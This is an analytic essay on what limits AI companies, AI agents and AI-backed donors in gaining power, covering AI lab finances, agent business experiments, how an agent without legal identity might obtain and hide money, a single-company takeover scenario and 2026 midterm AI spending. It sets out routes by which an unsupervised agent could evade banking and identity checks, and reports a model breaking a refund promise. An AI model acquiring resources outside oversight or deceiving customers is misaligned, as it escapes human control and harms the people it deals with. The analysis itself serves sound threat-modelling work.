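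OpenAI could ask investors for the difference, but they have become more cautious. It has cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought, but has still struggled to raise the full $20 billion. By November it had secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The full $20 billion would last about five months at the rate OpenAI expects to use up cash in 2026.

Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, so advertising might bring in money from the rest. OpenAI says its advertising brings in $3 billion a year at the current rate. That is about $2.50 a year for each weekly user, so advertising has so far earned rather little from a very large audience.

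Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Its November 2026 share offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company. A private sale brought in another $26 billion. Together with its June reserves, these proceeds total about $237 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* gives its fixed or guaranteed commitments as at least $265.6 billion, so Anthropic could pay almost 90% of them without further revenue.

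There is a larger estimate of what Anthropic owes. A draft prospectus listed $518 billion of cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, which Anthropic largely cannot cancel, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The larger figure may include longer or conditional agreements. (The Korea Times has the whole sum falling in the coming year, which can hardly be right for a company that spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025. Business Standard's copy of the same news agency report has "coming years".)

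Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than its computing bill. Computing and infrastructure cost about 160% of its revenue in 2025, 55% in the first half of 2026 and around 30% in the third quarter. However, its minimum commitments average $66 billion a year, almost as much as its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its revenue stopped growing, it would again rely on its reserves and investors.

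Anthropic's revenue growth is already slowing, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would pass $1 trillion a year in less than two years, so growth will almost certainly slow further. The company's finances depend on whether revenue outgrows the commitments before it levels off.

Competition could also hold revenue down. OpenAI regained customers in 2026 partly by cutting prices aggressively. If AI labour becomes extremely cheap, as the bottleneck argument assumes, the companies that sell it may not earn much from each task, so cheap AI labour helps buyers more reliably than sellers.

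### Whether lenders are pulling back

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies that borrow to build data centres. Lenders can therefore hold back an AI company even if it borrows nothing itself.

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) summarises the US central bank's November report on financial stability, which put the largest US banks' exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and others involved in financing advanced computing at close to $1 trillion. Debt tied to advanced computing exceeded $680 billion.

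Many lenders now want better terms. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*, investors in one common type of data-centre bond recently demanded 2.57 percentage points more interest than the US government pays, up from 1.95 points early in the year. The increase adds about $6 million a year to the cost of borrowing $1 billion, which is a nuisance for a profitable company but would rarely stop a project.

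Weaker borrowers face much higher rates. *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay*, a market survey in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, reports that investors sold the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, until some yielded about 15%. At that rate, borrowing $1 billion would cost $150 million a year in interest. Nebius, a similar company, failed to sell bonds in September and had to take a $3.5 billion loan secured on its assets instead.

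Banks also limit how much they will lend to any one borrower. US law generally caps a national bank's unsecured loans to a single borrower at 15% of the bank's capital, so a bank with $100 billion of capital could lend one borrower at most $15 billion unsecured, whatever the interest rate. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports in *AI放款太集中、銀行開始降風險 星際之門在內資料中心貸款求售* that some major banks withdrew from a $63 billion financing for Anthropic because too much of their lending already depended on the company.

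Each bank's limit does not cap the whole market, because banks can sell loans to other investors or pay insurers to take on 20–50% of a loan's risk. The insurance costs 50–70% of what the bank expects to earn on the insured part. UDN reports that ING and Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800 million of data-centre loans. Buyers were offering more than 90% of face value for loans to sites in Texas and Wisconsin, but only about 85% for one in New Mexico that had trouble getting permission for its power supply. Buyers evidently still want most of this debt at a modest discount.

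The strongest borrowers have hardly reduced their borrowing. The largest cloud companies issued $296 billion of bonds in 2026, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for the full year. The bank expects $440 billion in 2027. Investors wanted so many Anthropic shares that the company increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million and priced them above its planned range.

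Some people cite this demand and Anthropic's sales as evidence that money is becoming less of a limit on AI companies, while others expect the limit to tighten because of the banks' withdrawal and OpenAI's stalled revenue. Each view is accurate for different companies. Higher interest costs the big cloud firms some of their profit, but it may leave a small chip-rental company unable to borrow at all. OpenAI is between the two because its large reserves give it time to recover but are not enough to pay for its plans.

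A failure at one AI company could make it harder for its rivals to raise money, even if their own sales were healthy. Oracle and Nvidia both rely on OpenAI as a major customer, so if OpenAI could not pay, their lenders and shareholders would lose money too. When news of OpenAI's weak sales broke in December, CoreWeave's shares fell by 12% in a day.

Some investors also stand to gain from continuing to fund a company in ways that have little to do with its prospects. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon all took part in Anthropic's $26 billion private sale, and several of them sell it chips or computing power. Part of the money these suppliers invest will come back to them as orders, so they are less likely than ordinary investors to refuse funding.

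Covert operations and conspirators depend much less on financial markets. A government does not need to earn a return on propaganda, and a few million dollars would pay for a sizeable operation. A small group could raise taxes once it controlled a state. Before then, it would need only a few rich supporters, but each of them might report the plan.

### What AI agents earn in experiments

An AI agent acting for itself would need money for computing power, and the most direct way to get it would be to run a business or sell its labour. The company Andon Labs tests how well AI agents run a business in a simulation called Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices and refills a vending machine.

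In the original version, published in February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But its results varied widely between runs. In one, it mistakenly treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

A second version covers a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to cheat, and scores agents by their final cash balance. The best model in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,500. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. During that run, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

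Real customers were harder to manage. In Project Vend, which Andon Labs and Anthropic ran in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's funds fell from $1,000 to under $800. Staff talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Later that year, newer models with better tools made the shop profitable in most weeks. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give its stock away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

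The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed for pay. The projects include designing a building and animating a video, and the median one took a professional about 11 hours and paid $200. The agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which were worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000.

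These scores are old by AI standards, and current models would probably do much better. An agent would also have to cover its running costs. At an illustrative $20 an hour, a server powerful enough to run a large AI model costs about $175,000 a year, so the $7,500 profit from the best Vending-Bench run mentioned above would pay for less than 16 days. An agent could spend far less by paying for a model only when using it, but it would then depend on the company that sold the model.

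Better skills may not solve the problem, because other people can use the same skills. Suppose an agent learns to do a $200 translation job with $2 of computing power. If customers can get an equally good translation from an ordinary chatbot, they will soon refuse to pay the agent much more than $2. To make a lasting profit, it would need something other AI systems lacked, such as a loyal audience, private information or a good reputation. An unsupervised agent often doesn't have enough time to build these.

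### Getting paid without a legal identity

An agent also has to collect and keep its earnings. AI systems are not legal persons, so an agent cannot own money or sign an enforceable contract in its own name. It could not sue a customer who refused to pay, so it would have to ask for payment in advance, which customers are reluctant to give to a stranger.

Banks are a further obstacle. Before opening an account, a US bank must generally collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. An AI agent can't truthfully provide these details. Many freelance marketplaces and payment services also check identities.

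AI agents can already spend their users' money. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that let an agent pay for its user's shopping. The user owns the account and can set a spending limit or cancel the agent's access, so these systems give the agent no money of its own.

An AI agent might use a company in place of a legal identity of its own. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some US laws a person could set up a limited liability company, write rules that bind it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then leave. Many states dissolve such a company if it has no members for some months, and courts might refuse to recognise the arrangement. A simpler plan is to keep a human owner who does what the agent suggests. Banks would deal with the owner as usual, but the owner could take the money.

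Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank at first, since anyone with the right software can create a wallet. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. It later promoted a joke cryptocurrency that other people had created, and the coins they sent to its wallet were soon worth over $1 million. Its success came from attracting attention rather than doing useful work. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, supervised its posts and looked after the money.

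An AI agent can still face identity and banking checks when it spends cryptocurrency. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars usually check identities, and most large cloud companies expect a card or bank account. Some smaller suppliers accept cryptocurrency and ask customers for little information.

An agent might also steal or commit fraud, which do not require a customer's consent. It would still have to hide the money and move it past banks that look for suspicious payments, and its victims would have a reason to find it.

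These barriers slow an honest agent more than a deceptive one, and their strength depends on how carefully people check. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. If companies that specialise in AI miss so many forbidden customers, some small suppliers will probably miss a forbidden AI agent. For now, the easiest way round the legal barriers is a willing human partner. Agents that need one are not fully independent, although a single partner could serve thousands of them.

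### Whether one company could outgrow the world economy

So far, AI companies have depended on other people's money. Tom Davidson of the AI research organisation Forethought has described how a company might stop needing it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is mainly about countries, but ends with the case of a single company that comes to produce more than half of the world's output.

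His argument has two main steps:

1. A company gains a monopoly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. It might be the first to automate AI research, then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging rivals. Because AI would by then do far more thinking than people, the company would control almost all of the world's cognitive labour.
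2. It uses that labour to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots, before a rival catches up.

The second step is necessary because thinking alone does not produce goods. The company could not simply buy what it needed. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times the world's annual output, and even $1 trillion a year would buy very little of that. The company would instead need machines that build more machines. He generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to expand it. If the capital doubles every month, then

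$$\$1 \text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512 \text{ trillion},$$

which is more than everyone else has.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

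The table assumes that everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion. If theirs grew too, the company would need longer.

Davidson originally estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AGI (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) arrives. At that rate, the company would have less than half a percent of the world's capital after nine months. Monthly doubling is a very demanding assumption. On Davidson's figures, $1 of capital now produces about 25 cents of output a year, so the company's capital would have to be more than 30 times as productive to double every month, even if the company reinvested all its output immediately. Its machines would also have to build copies of the mines, chip factories and power stations they relied on, because the slowest of these to expand would limit the company's growth.

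The starting sum matters much less. If the company started with $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, it would need only about three more doublings, a delay of about three months if its machines really did double every month.

No company currently looks close to a monopoly. OpenAI led the market in 2025, Anthropic overtook it in 2026, and Google and Amazon released well-received models late that year. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because Davidson imagines a sudden lead from automating AI research, which no company has fully done yet. But a company with such a lead would still have to keep it long enough to build its factories, while suppliers and investors would have strong reasons to help its rivals.

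Davidson's main doubt about whether a country could outgrow the world is that technology spreads, because imitators can avoid much of the work of discovery. He cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. He thinks this would hurt a company less than a country, because a country's firms compete to sell its technology abroad, while a single company can refuse any sale that would help others catch up.

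A company that refuses to sell earns less, and it would need revenue or investors to get its first trillion dollars. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take nearly 15 years to bring in that much revenue, before any costs. A monopolist could charge more and attract more investment, but rivals could learn from the outputs of every model it sold, and buyers could take its robots apart.

The AI company would also need help from existing manufacturers. For example, ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Such a supplier could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a second AI company to offer better terms. It might eventually be possible to replace the supplier, but building a substitute would use up part of the AI company's nine months.

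Davidson acknowledges that governments would have strong reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could also make weapons. He expects the company to lobby fiercely, fight competition cases in court and try to make the government dependent on its services. Delaying intervention might be enough, and competition cases can take years. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not rule against the company until August 2024.

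However, governments have faster tools than competition law. Factories worth trillions of dollars are hard to hide, and the government where each one stands can tax it, seize it or refuse it a permit. Even officials who don't mean to stop construction can delay it for months, as the power permit in New Mexico shows. The company would therefore have the best chance if it won over its government first, in which case political influence would come before economic dominance.

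Davidson thinks the outcome is plausible but unlikely, because the company would need the monopoly, the self-copying machines and freedom from government intervention all at once. He notes that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth much.

He later made the argument more plausible by starting the nine months after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, rather than at the arrival of AGI. By then the company would have much more capable AI to design its machines, so its capital might double in less than a year. The amendment helps only if such an explosion happens. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, suggests that a shortage of computing power could prevent it.

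## Votes and what campaign spending buys

A company that wants a friendly government can try to help elect one. Its money can pay for adverts and canvassers, but the votes belong to voters, who have one each. In the 2026 US midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term, two rival networks of AI donors spent more than $100 million between them. Many of the candidates they backed won, often in seats those candidates were already very likely to win. Experiments suggest that campaigning changes few votes in contests between well-known parties, but can change more when voters know little about the candidates.

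### A fixed supply on a fixed date

The number of eligible voters limits the number of votes, and US federal law makes it a crime to pay someone for voting. An organisation can lawfully pay for persuasion and for reminders that get its supporters to the polls.

Elections are also held on fixed dates, so an organisation that can use AI to write a year's worth of leaflets in an afternoon must still wait for the next vote. Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. A donor whose candidates lose in November 2026 must wait until November 2028 for the next full set of contests, with only a few special elections in between.

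Short-lived persuasion is less useful when an election has a fixed date. In 2006 Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let the political scientists Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw randomise when and where about $2 million of his early television and radio adverts ran. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reported that the adverts raised his support strongly, but the gain soon disappeared. Voters won over by the adverts in January would probably have drifted back long before the November election.

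An AI company needs votes only when it wants to change who makes the laws, and a covert operation usually wants votes for somebody else. Conspirators who plan to take over a state by force don't need votes. AI agents cannot vote, so they would have to win over people who can.

### From opinion to votes, seats and laws

An organisation can win over the public and still not get the law it wants, because people hold opinions on hundreds of issues but have only one vote for all of them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates, whose party was much friendlier to the industry.

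Seats are not proportional to votes either. Suppose a country has three districts of 100 voters each, and candidates who favour strict AI rules win 90 votes in the first district and 45 in each of the others. They get 180 votes, or 60% of the total, but only one of the three seats. Six more votes in each of the other two districts would give them all three seats, while extra votes in the first would not change the result.

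Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee donors the laws they want. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, spent over $2 million on adverts supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Donalds then backed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. The funders had no means of holding him to their view.

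A bill in Congress must pass both chambers and avoid a president's veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The Democrats won heavily in 2026 but will still have only 55 or 56 Senate seats, so they cannot pass most laws alone. A company that opposes regulation needs the support of far fewer senators than one that wants a new law, because 41 senators can block most bills.

### What field experiments on campaigning found

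In field experiments on campaigning, a campaign randomly chooses which voters to visit, phone or write to, and researchers later ask those voters and a control group whom they support. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

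They found that campaigns persuaded some voters in two situations. The first was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify people who might care. The second was when contact came long before election day and researchers measured its effect immediately, but that effect faded. Even with an average effect of zero, there may be effects too small for the surveys to detect, and these could matter in a very close race.

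Adverts do slightly better, at least when people have to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly using adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, 2020). The average advert moved vote choice by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. The effect varied little with who had paid for the advert, whether it attacked or praised a candidate, or which state the viewer lived in.

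Campaigns can also gain votes by getting supporters to turn out. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) used an experiment with two million voters in five closely fought states to study a programme that spent $8.9 million on social media adverts against Donald Trump over eight months in 2020. They detected no effect on average turnout, but estimated that turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden. The programme cost at least $4.45 a person, so each extra Biden-leaning voter cost more than $1,100.

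These effects are far smaller than those of chatbots in laboratory studies. But the participants in those studies had agreed to talk, and no opposing campaign was trying to persuade them at the same time. A field experiment would give a fairer comparison if a campaign offered AI conversations to a random half of its target voters and researchers surveyed both halves near polling day.

### Why little-known candidates are different

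In a US general election, the ballot usually shows each candidate's party, and most voters have settled views about the parties, so an advert has to compete with what they already believe. In a primary, where a party's voters choose their candidate, all the candidates have the same party label. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, which have no candidates.

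Other studies suggest that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less well. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared places that saw different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018. Television adverts had much larger effects in races for lesser offices, such as state treasurer, than in presidential races. Broockman and Kalla later found that during the 2020 campaign, messages about Biden persuaded people more than messages about Trump, whom voters knew better.

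Primaries also have fewer voters than general elections. A 2-point lead is 6,000 votes in a general election with 300,000 voters but only 1,200 in a primary with 60,000. In a district that always elects the same party, voters in that party's primary effectively choose the member of Congress.

According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the Leading the Future network thought primaries were the better place to build candidates' name recognition and shape their views on AI. It put $27.4 million into them.

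### The AI networks in 2026

Both networks worked mainly through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future wants light national rules that would override state AI laws. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation. Scripps News (2026) reports that Public First Action, its fundraising arm, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

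Anthropic donated to the network's nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The restriction may have less effect than it seems to, because the nonprofit can pay for its other work with Anthropic's money, which leaves more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

By Bloomberg's count, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First says it spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Other published totals are much lower. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites $79 million for all AI super PACs together. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives only $29 million for groups that favour the industry.

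| Sum | Whose spending | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | The network's election spending | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First | The group's own total | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks | Primaries only | Sledge |
| Over $29 million | Groups that favour the industry | Direct spending on candidates, from autumn filings | Rouhandeh |

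The first two rows add up to $117 million, which is $38 million more than the figure for all AI super PACs. Part of the difference is the $2 million spent supporting Donalds for governor, which a tally of House and Senate races leaves out. Some money also passed through other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First sent to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian who wrote a state AI law. Filings also omit much of what nonprofits spend on issue adverts. None of this accounts for the whole gap, and Public First's own total is harder to check than one from official filings.

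Larger sums refer to money that the networks had raised or expected, not what they spent on campaigns. Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, and Scripps News puts the group's funding at $125 million.

Bloomberg published its count of Leading the Future's wins while two of the network's races were still undecided. One was the Senate race in Mississippi, where the network backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. She lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). The network's final count is therefore 41 or 42 wins out of 48, depending on the other race.

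### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's 85% win rate is weak evidence that its spending worked, because it spent widely on safe seats, which one party wins almost regardless of the campaign. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect.

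The AI networks followed an established practice. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes how industry groups spend fairly small sums backing near-certain winners to earn goodwill and improve their win record. In 2024, 82% of the candidates endorsed by an advocacy group linked to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase already had at least a 75% chance of winning. Such spending may get a donor a hearing, but it does not change who sits in Congress.

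Public First's lower win rate is also poor evidence that its money failed, because a group that picks harder races will lose more of them. Donors also send money to candidates who are at risk of losing. A Republican who is far ahead in a Republican state does not need $4 million of late advertising, so the candidates who receive it will lose more often than those who don't, even if every advert helps.

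Primaries have the same problem. White, in *Election results*, finds that crypto and AI super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they spent money in the primaries. Yet 28% of the $133.8 million spent went to the losing side. Most of the 88 races were easy wins, and much of the money went to a few bitter contests.

A better measure would compare each result with a forecast made before the money arrived. The best measure would come from a donor listing 40 similar races and funding 20 of them at random. Few donors would accept that, because it might leave out the candidate they care about most.

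### A primary in Manhattan and a Senate race in South Carolina

The biggest fight between the two networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Together, the networks put more than 40% of their primary money into this contest.

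The newsletter HR NEWS (2026) gives a lower total for Bores of $13.2 million, based on filings. This fits Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both sides, so the higher figure for Bores probably includes spending that the networks did not report as direct support.

Bores's side spent nearly twice the $8 million spent against him, but less than that sum and the money supporting the winner, Micah Lasher, combined. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million on Lasher, which brought the total to $18 million, compared with $13–15 million for Bores. (Bloomberg also owns the news agency whose totals appear above.) Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman. With 85% of the votes counted, he led Bores by 39.1% to 35%.

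Bores needed only about one voter in 50 to switch from Lasher to him, so $8 million of hostile adverts could have caused his defeat. The adverts could also have helped him. Sledge reports that many observers thought they let Bores run as an enemy of the AI industry. Nobody can settle this from one result, because there was no identical race without the adverts to compare it with.

Even if Leading the Future did decide the race, it gained little on policy, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Its real aim may have been to show other legislators what could happen to them.

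The South Carolina Senate race was a general election with party labels, in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. As the race tightened, groups linked to Leading the Future spent heavily to help the Republican senator, Darline Graham, keep her seat, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Published figures for the AI money range from $4.1 million (White) to $4.8 million (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The counts include different committees and probably stop at different dates.

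| | Manhattan House primary | South Carolina Senate race |
|---|---|---|
| AI money | $8 million against Bores, $13–15 million for him | $4.1–4.8 million for Graham |
| Party labels | Same for all the leading candidates | Republican against Democrat |
| Other pressures | $10 million from another super PAC for Lasher | A strong national swing to the Democrats |
| Result | Bores lost by about 4 points | Graham lost |

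Partisanship and the national mood seem to have far outweighed campaign spending in South Carolina. The Manhattan race was closer to the conditions in which campaigning works, but both sides had plenty to spend, so each side's spending may have cancelled much of the other's effect.

### What it should cost to swing a close race

Suppose that 300,000 people vote and the winner leads by 2 points, or 6,000 votes. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which narrows the gap by two. About 3,000 switched votes therefore decide the race. At $100 each, a little above the highest estimate for chatbots in Chen and colleagues' study, they would cost

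$$3{,}000 \times \$100 = \$300{,}000.$$

A campaign that brought out new supporters instead would need about 6,000 of them, because each adds only one vote.

Campaign spending probably cannot win large numbers of votes for candidates at $100 each. If it could, the $8 million spent against Bores would have been enough to swing 26 such races, and the AI networks could have chosen every member of Congress, which they did not do.

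The next table shows how the cost changes with the persuasion effect, assuming that it costs $1 to reach one voter.

| Persuasion effect | Voters to reach | Total cost | Cost per switched vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 60,000 | $60,000 | $20 |
| 1 point | 300,000 | $300,000 | $100 |
| 0.7 points | 429,000 | $429,000 | $143 |
| 0.1 points | 3 million | $3 million | $1,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No sum is enough | – |

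If an advert has an effect of 1 point, the campaign has to reach every voter. If the effect is 0.7 points, the average for the adverts that Coppock and colleagues tested, even reaching every voter would not be enough. The campaign can show people the same advert again, but a second viewing seldom works as well as the first. The number of voters therefore limits what the campaign can achieve, however rich its donor is.

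Recruiting people to talk to a chatbot would reach its limit even sooner. A typical congressional district has about 600,000 adults. At the rate Chen and colleagues estimated for their $1 advert, a district that size would yield around 260 votes, less than a tenth of the 3,000 required.

Another weakness of the $100 figure is that it comes from opinions about college fees for immigrants, a policy many participants had probably never considered. To change a vote, a campaign has to make someone abandon a party she may have supported for 20 years. A Republican can come to favour lower fees for immigrants and still vote Republican.

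Opponents can also spend. If the other side spends another $300,000 to win back 3,000 votes, the original result stands and the two sides have spent $600,000 between them. In 2026 the AI networks spent much less than some other donors. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million across the elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican fund, spent over $558 million and lost all five of its most expensive races.

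A few million dollars can do little against a large swing like the one in South Carolina, where the Republican lead fell by more than 18 points between the presidential race and Graham's defeat. If switching a vote cost $100, which field experiments suggest is much too low, $4.8 million would switch 48,000 votes. If turnout were similar to the state's 2022 election for governor, when about 1.7 million people voted, that would move the margin by 5.6 points, less than a third of the fall.

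Donors also have to know in advance which races will be close. Few would have looked for one in Mississippi early on, because the state had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1982. The day after the election, with about 96% of the vote counted, the candidates were a few dozen votes apart, a margin that a few thousand dollars might seem enough to decide. Colom's lead then grew as officials counted the remaining votes.

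In some elections, lopsided spending seems to go with victory. In California, opponents of a ballot measure to tax billionaires outspent its supporters by 250 to 1, and on election night the measure looked likely to fail. Voters have no party label to guide them on a ballot measure, and people who are unsure often vote against change. The AI networks did not have a spending advantage close to 250 to 1, least of all over each other.

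### Whether AI's unpopularity moved votes

AI was unpopular by election day. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In CBS News' exit poll, over half said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, although they ranked other issues higher. In Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown campaigned on the subject, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a data centre in their community backed him.

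NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among voters in closely fought contests. Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, publicised the poll. The figure measures which party voters preferred on the issue, and many of those voters would have chosen the Democrats anyway.

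It is much harder to establish whether the issue changed anyone's vote. People are poor judges of their own reasons for voting, and someone who has already decided to vote against the Republicans can easily name data centres as one more reason. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms. In 2026 voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump. According to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, 98% of people who voted for Democratic House candidates disapproved of his presidency.

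In the same poll, voters chose the country's top issue from six options: the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration. AI was not an option, so the poll does not measure how many would have chosen it.

The backlash against AI may have helped Andrews win South Carolina, where AI was prominent in the campaign and she called her opponent "Data Center Darline". But Mississippi also elected a Democrat, Colom, who campaigned on living costs and healthcare. Trump had won both states by about 20 points, so a Republican could evidently lose a safe state without the backlash. The comparison is rough because the states differ in many ways, and Leading the Future had also backed Colom's opponent.

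Party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First's Republicans favoured strict rules, so they should have done better if voters had mainly been punishing candidates for being soft on AI. One of them, Rhett Marques, lost the general election in an Alabama district that his party had redrawn in its own favour, after Public First had spent $960,000 to help him win the primary.

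An issue can still decide a close race even if few voters consider it their main concern. If 2% of voters switch from one candidate to the other over data centres, the margin moves by 4 points. A change that small would be hard to find in an exit poll, but it would have reversed the result of the 2-point race in the worked example.

Unpopularity has a clearer effect on the networks themselves. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future following strong protests from OpenAI staff. Another donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how much the public had turned against AI.

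If so, disapproval kept AI money out of the races where control of Congress was at stake. But experiments also show that campaigning works least well in general elections, so some of the retreat may have been a sensible spending decision.

A super PAC can also avoid the problem by not mentioning AI. Its adverts can discuss crime or taxes instead, and its name can leave out the donors' business, as with American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm. Official filings still list a super PAC's donors, so an opponent can use them in an attack. A nonprofit that runs adverts about issues need not name its donors, and a covert operation would hide them. Unpopularity therefore restrains an openly active AI company more than an actor whose involvement voters never discover.

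### How donors and critics read the results

Leading the Future claimed successes and intends to spend again in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. By that standard, the network can succeed without winning most of its expensive races, as long as enough legislators will listen to it. Most of the candidates it backed are now in Congress.

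Some of its opponents agreed that the money mattered. Before the election, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter rules on political money, told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off once the new Congress took office. The spending could have bought access to legislators even if the adverts changed hardly any votes.

Others thought the spending had backfired. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores said that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Both have an interest in saying so, because Carson will need donations for the next election and the claim makes the money spent on defeating Bores look badly spent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in October that AI money in politics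 was clearly not working, although his company's president was one of the main donors.

The two sides disagree most about how much members of Congress fear campaign spending against them. Leading the Future took its model from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent heavily to defeat a few opponents and deter the rest. Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024 after crypto groups spent tens of millions of dollars against him. In 2026 they spent more than $64 million to stop him returning, but he won. White argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to fear such spending. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, likewise expects them to fear voters more than AI donors.

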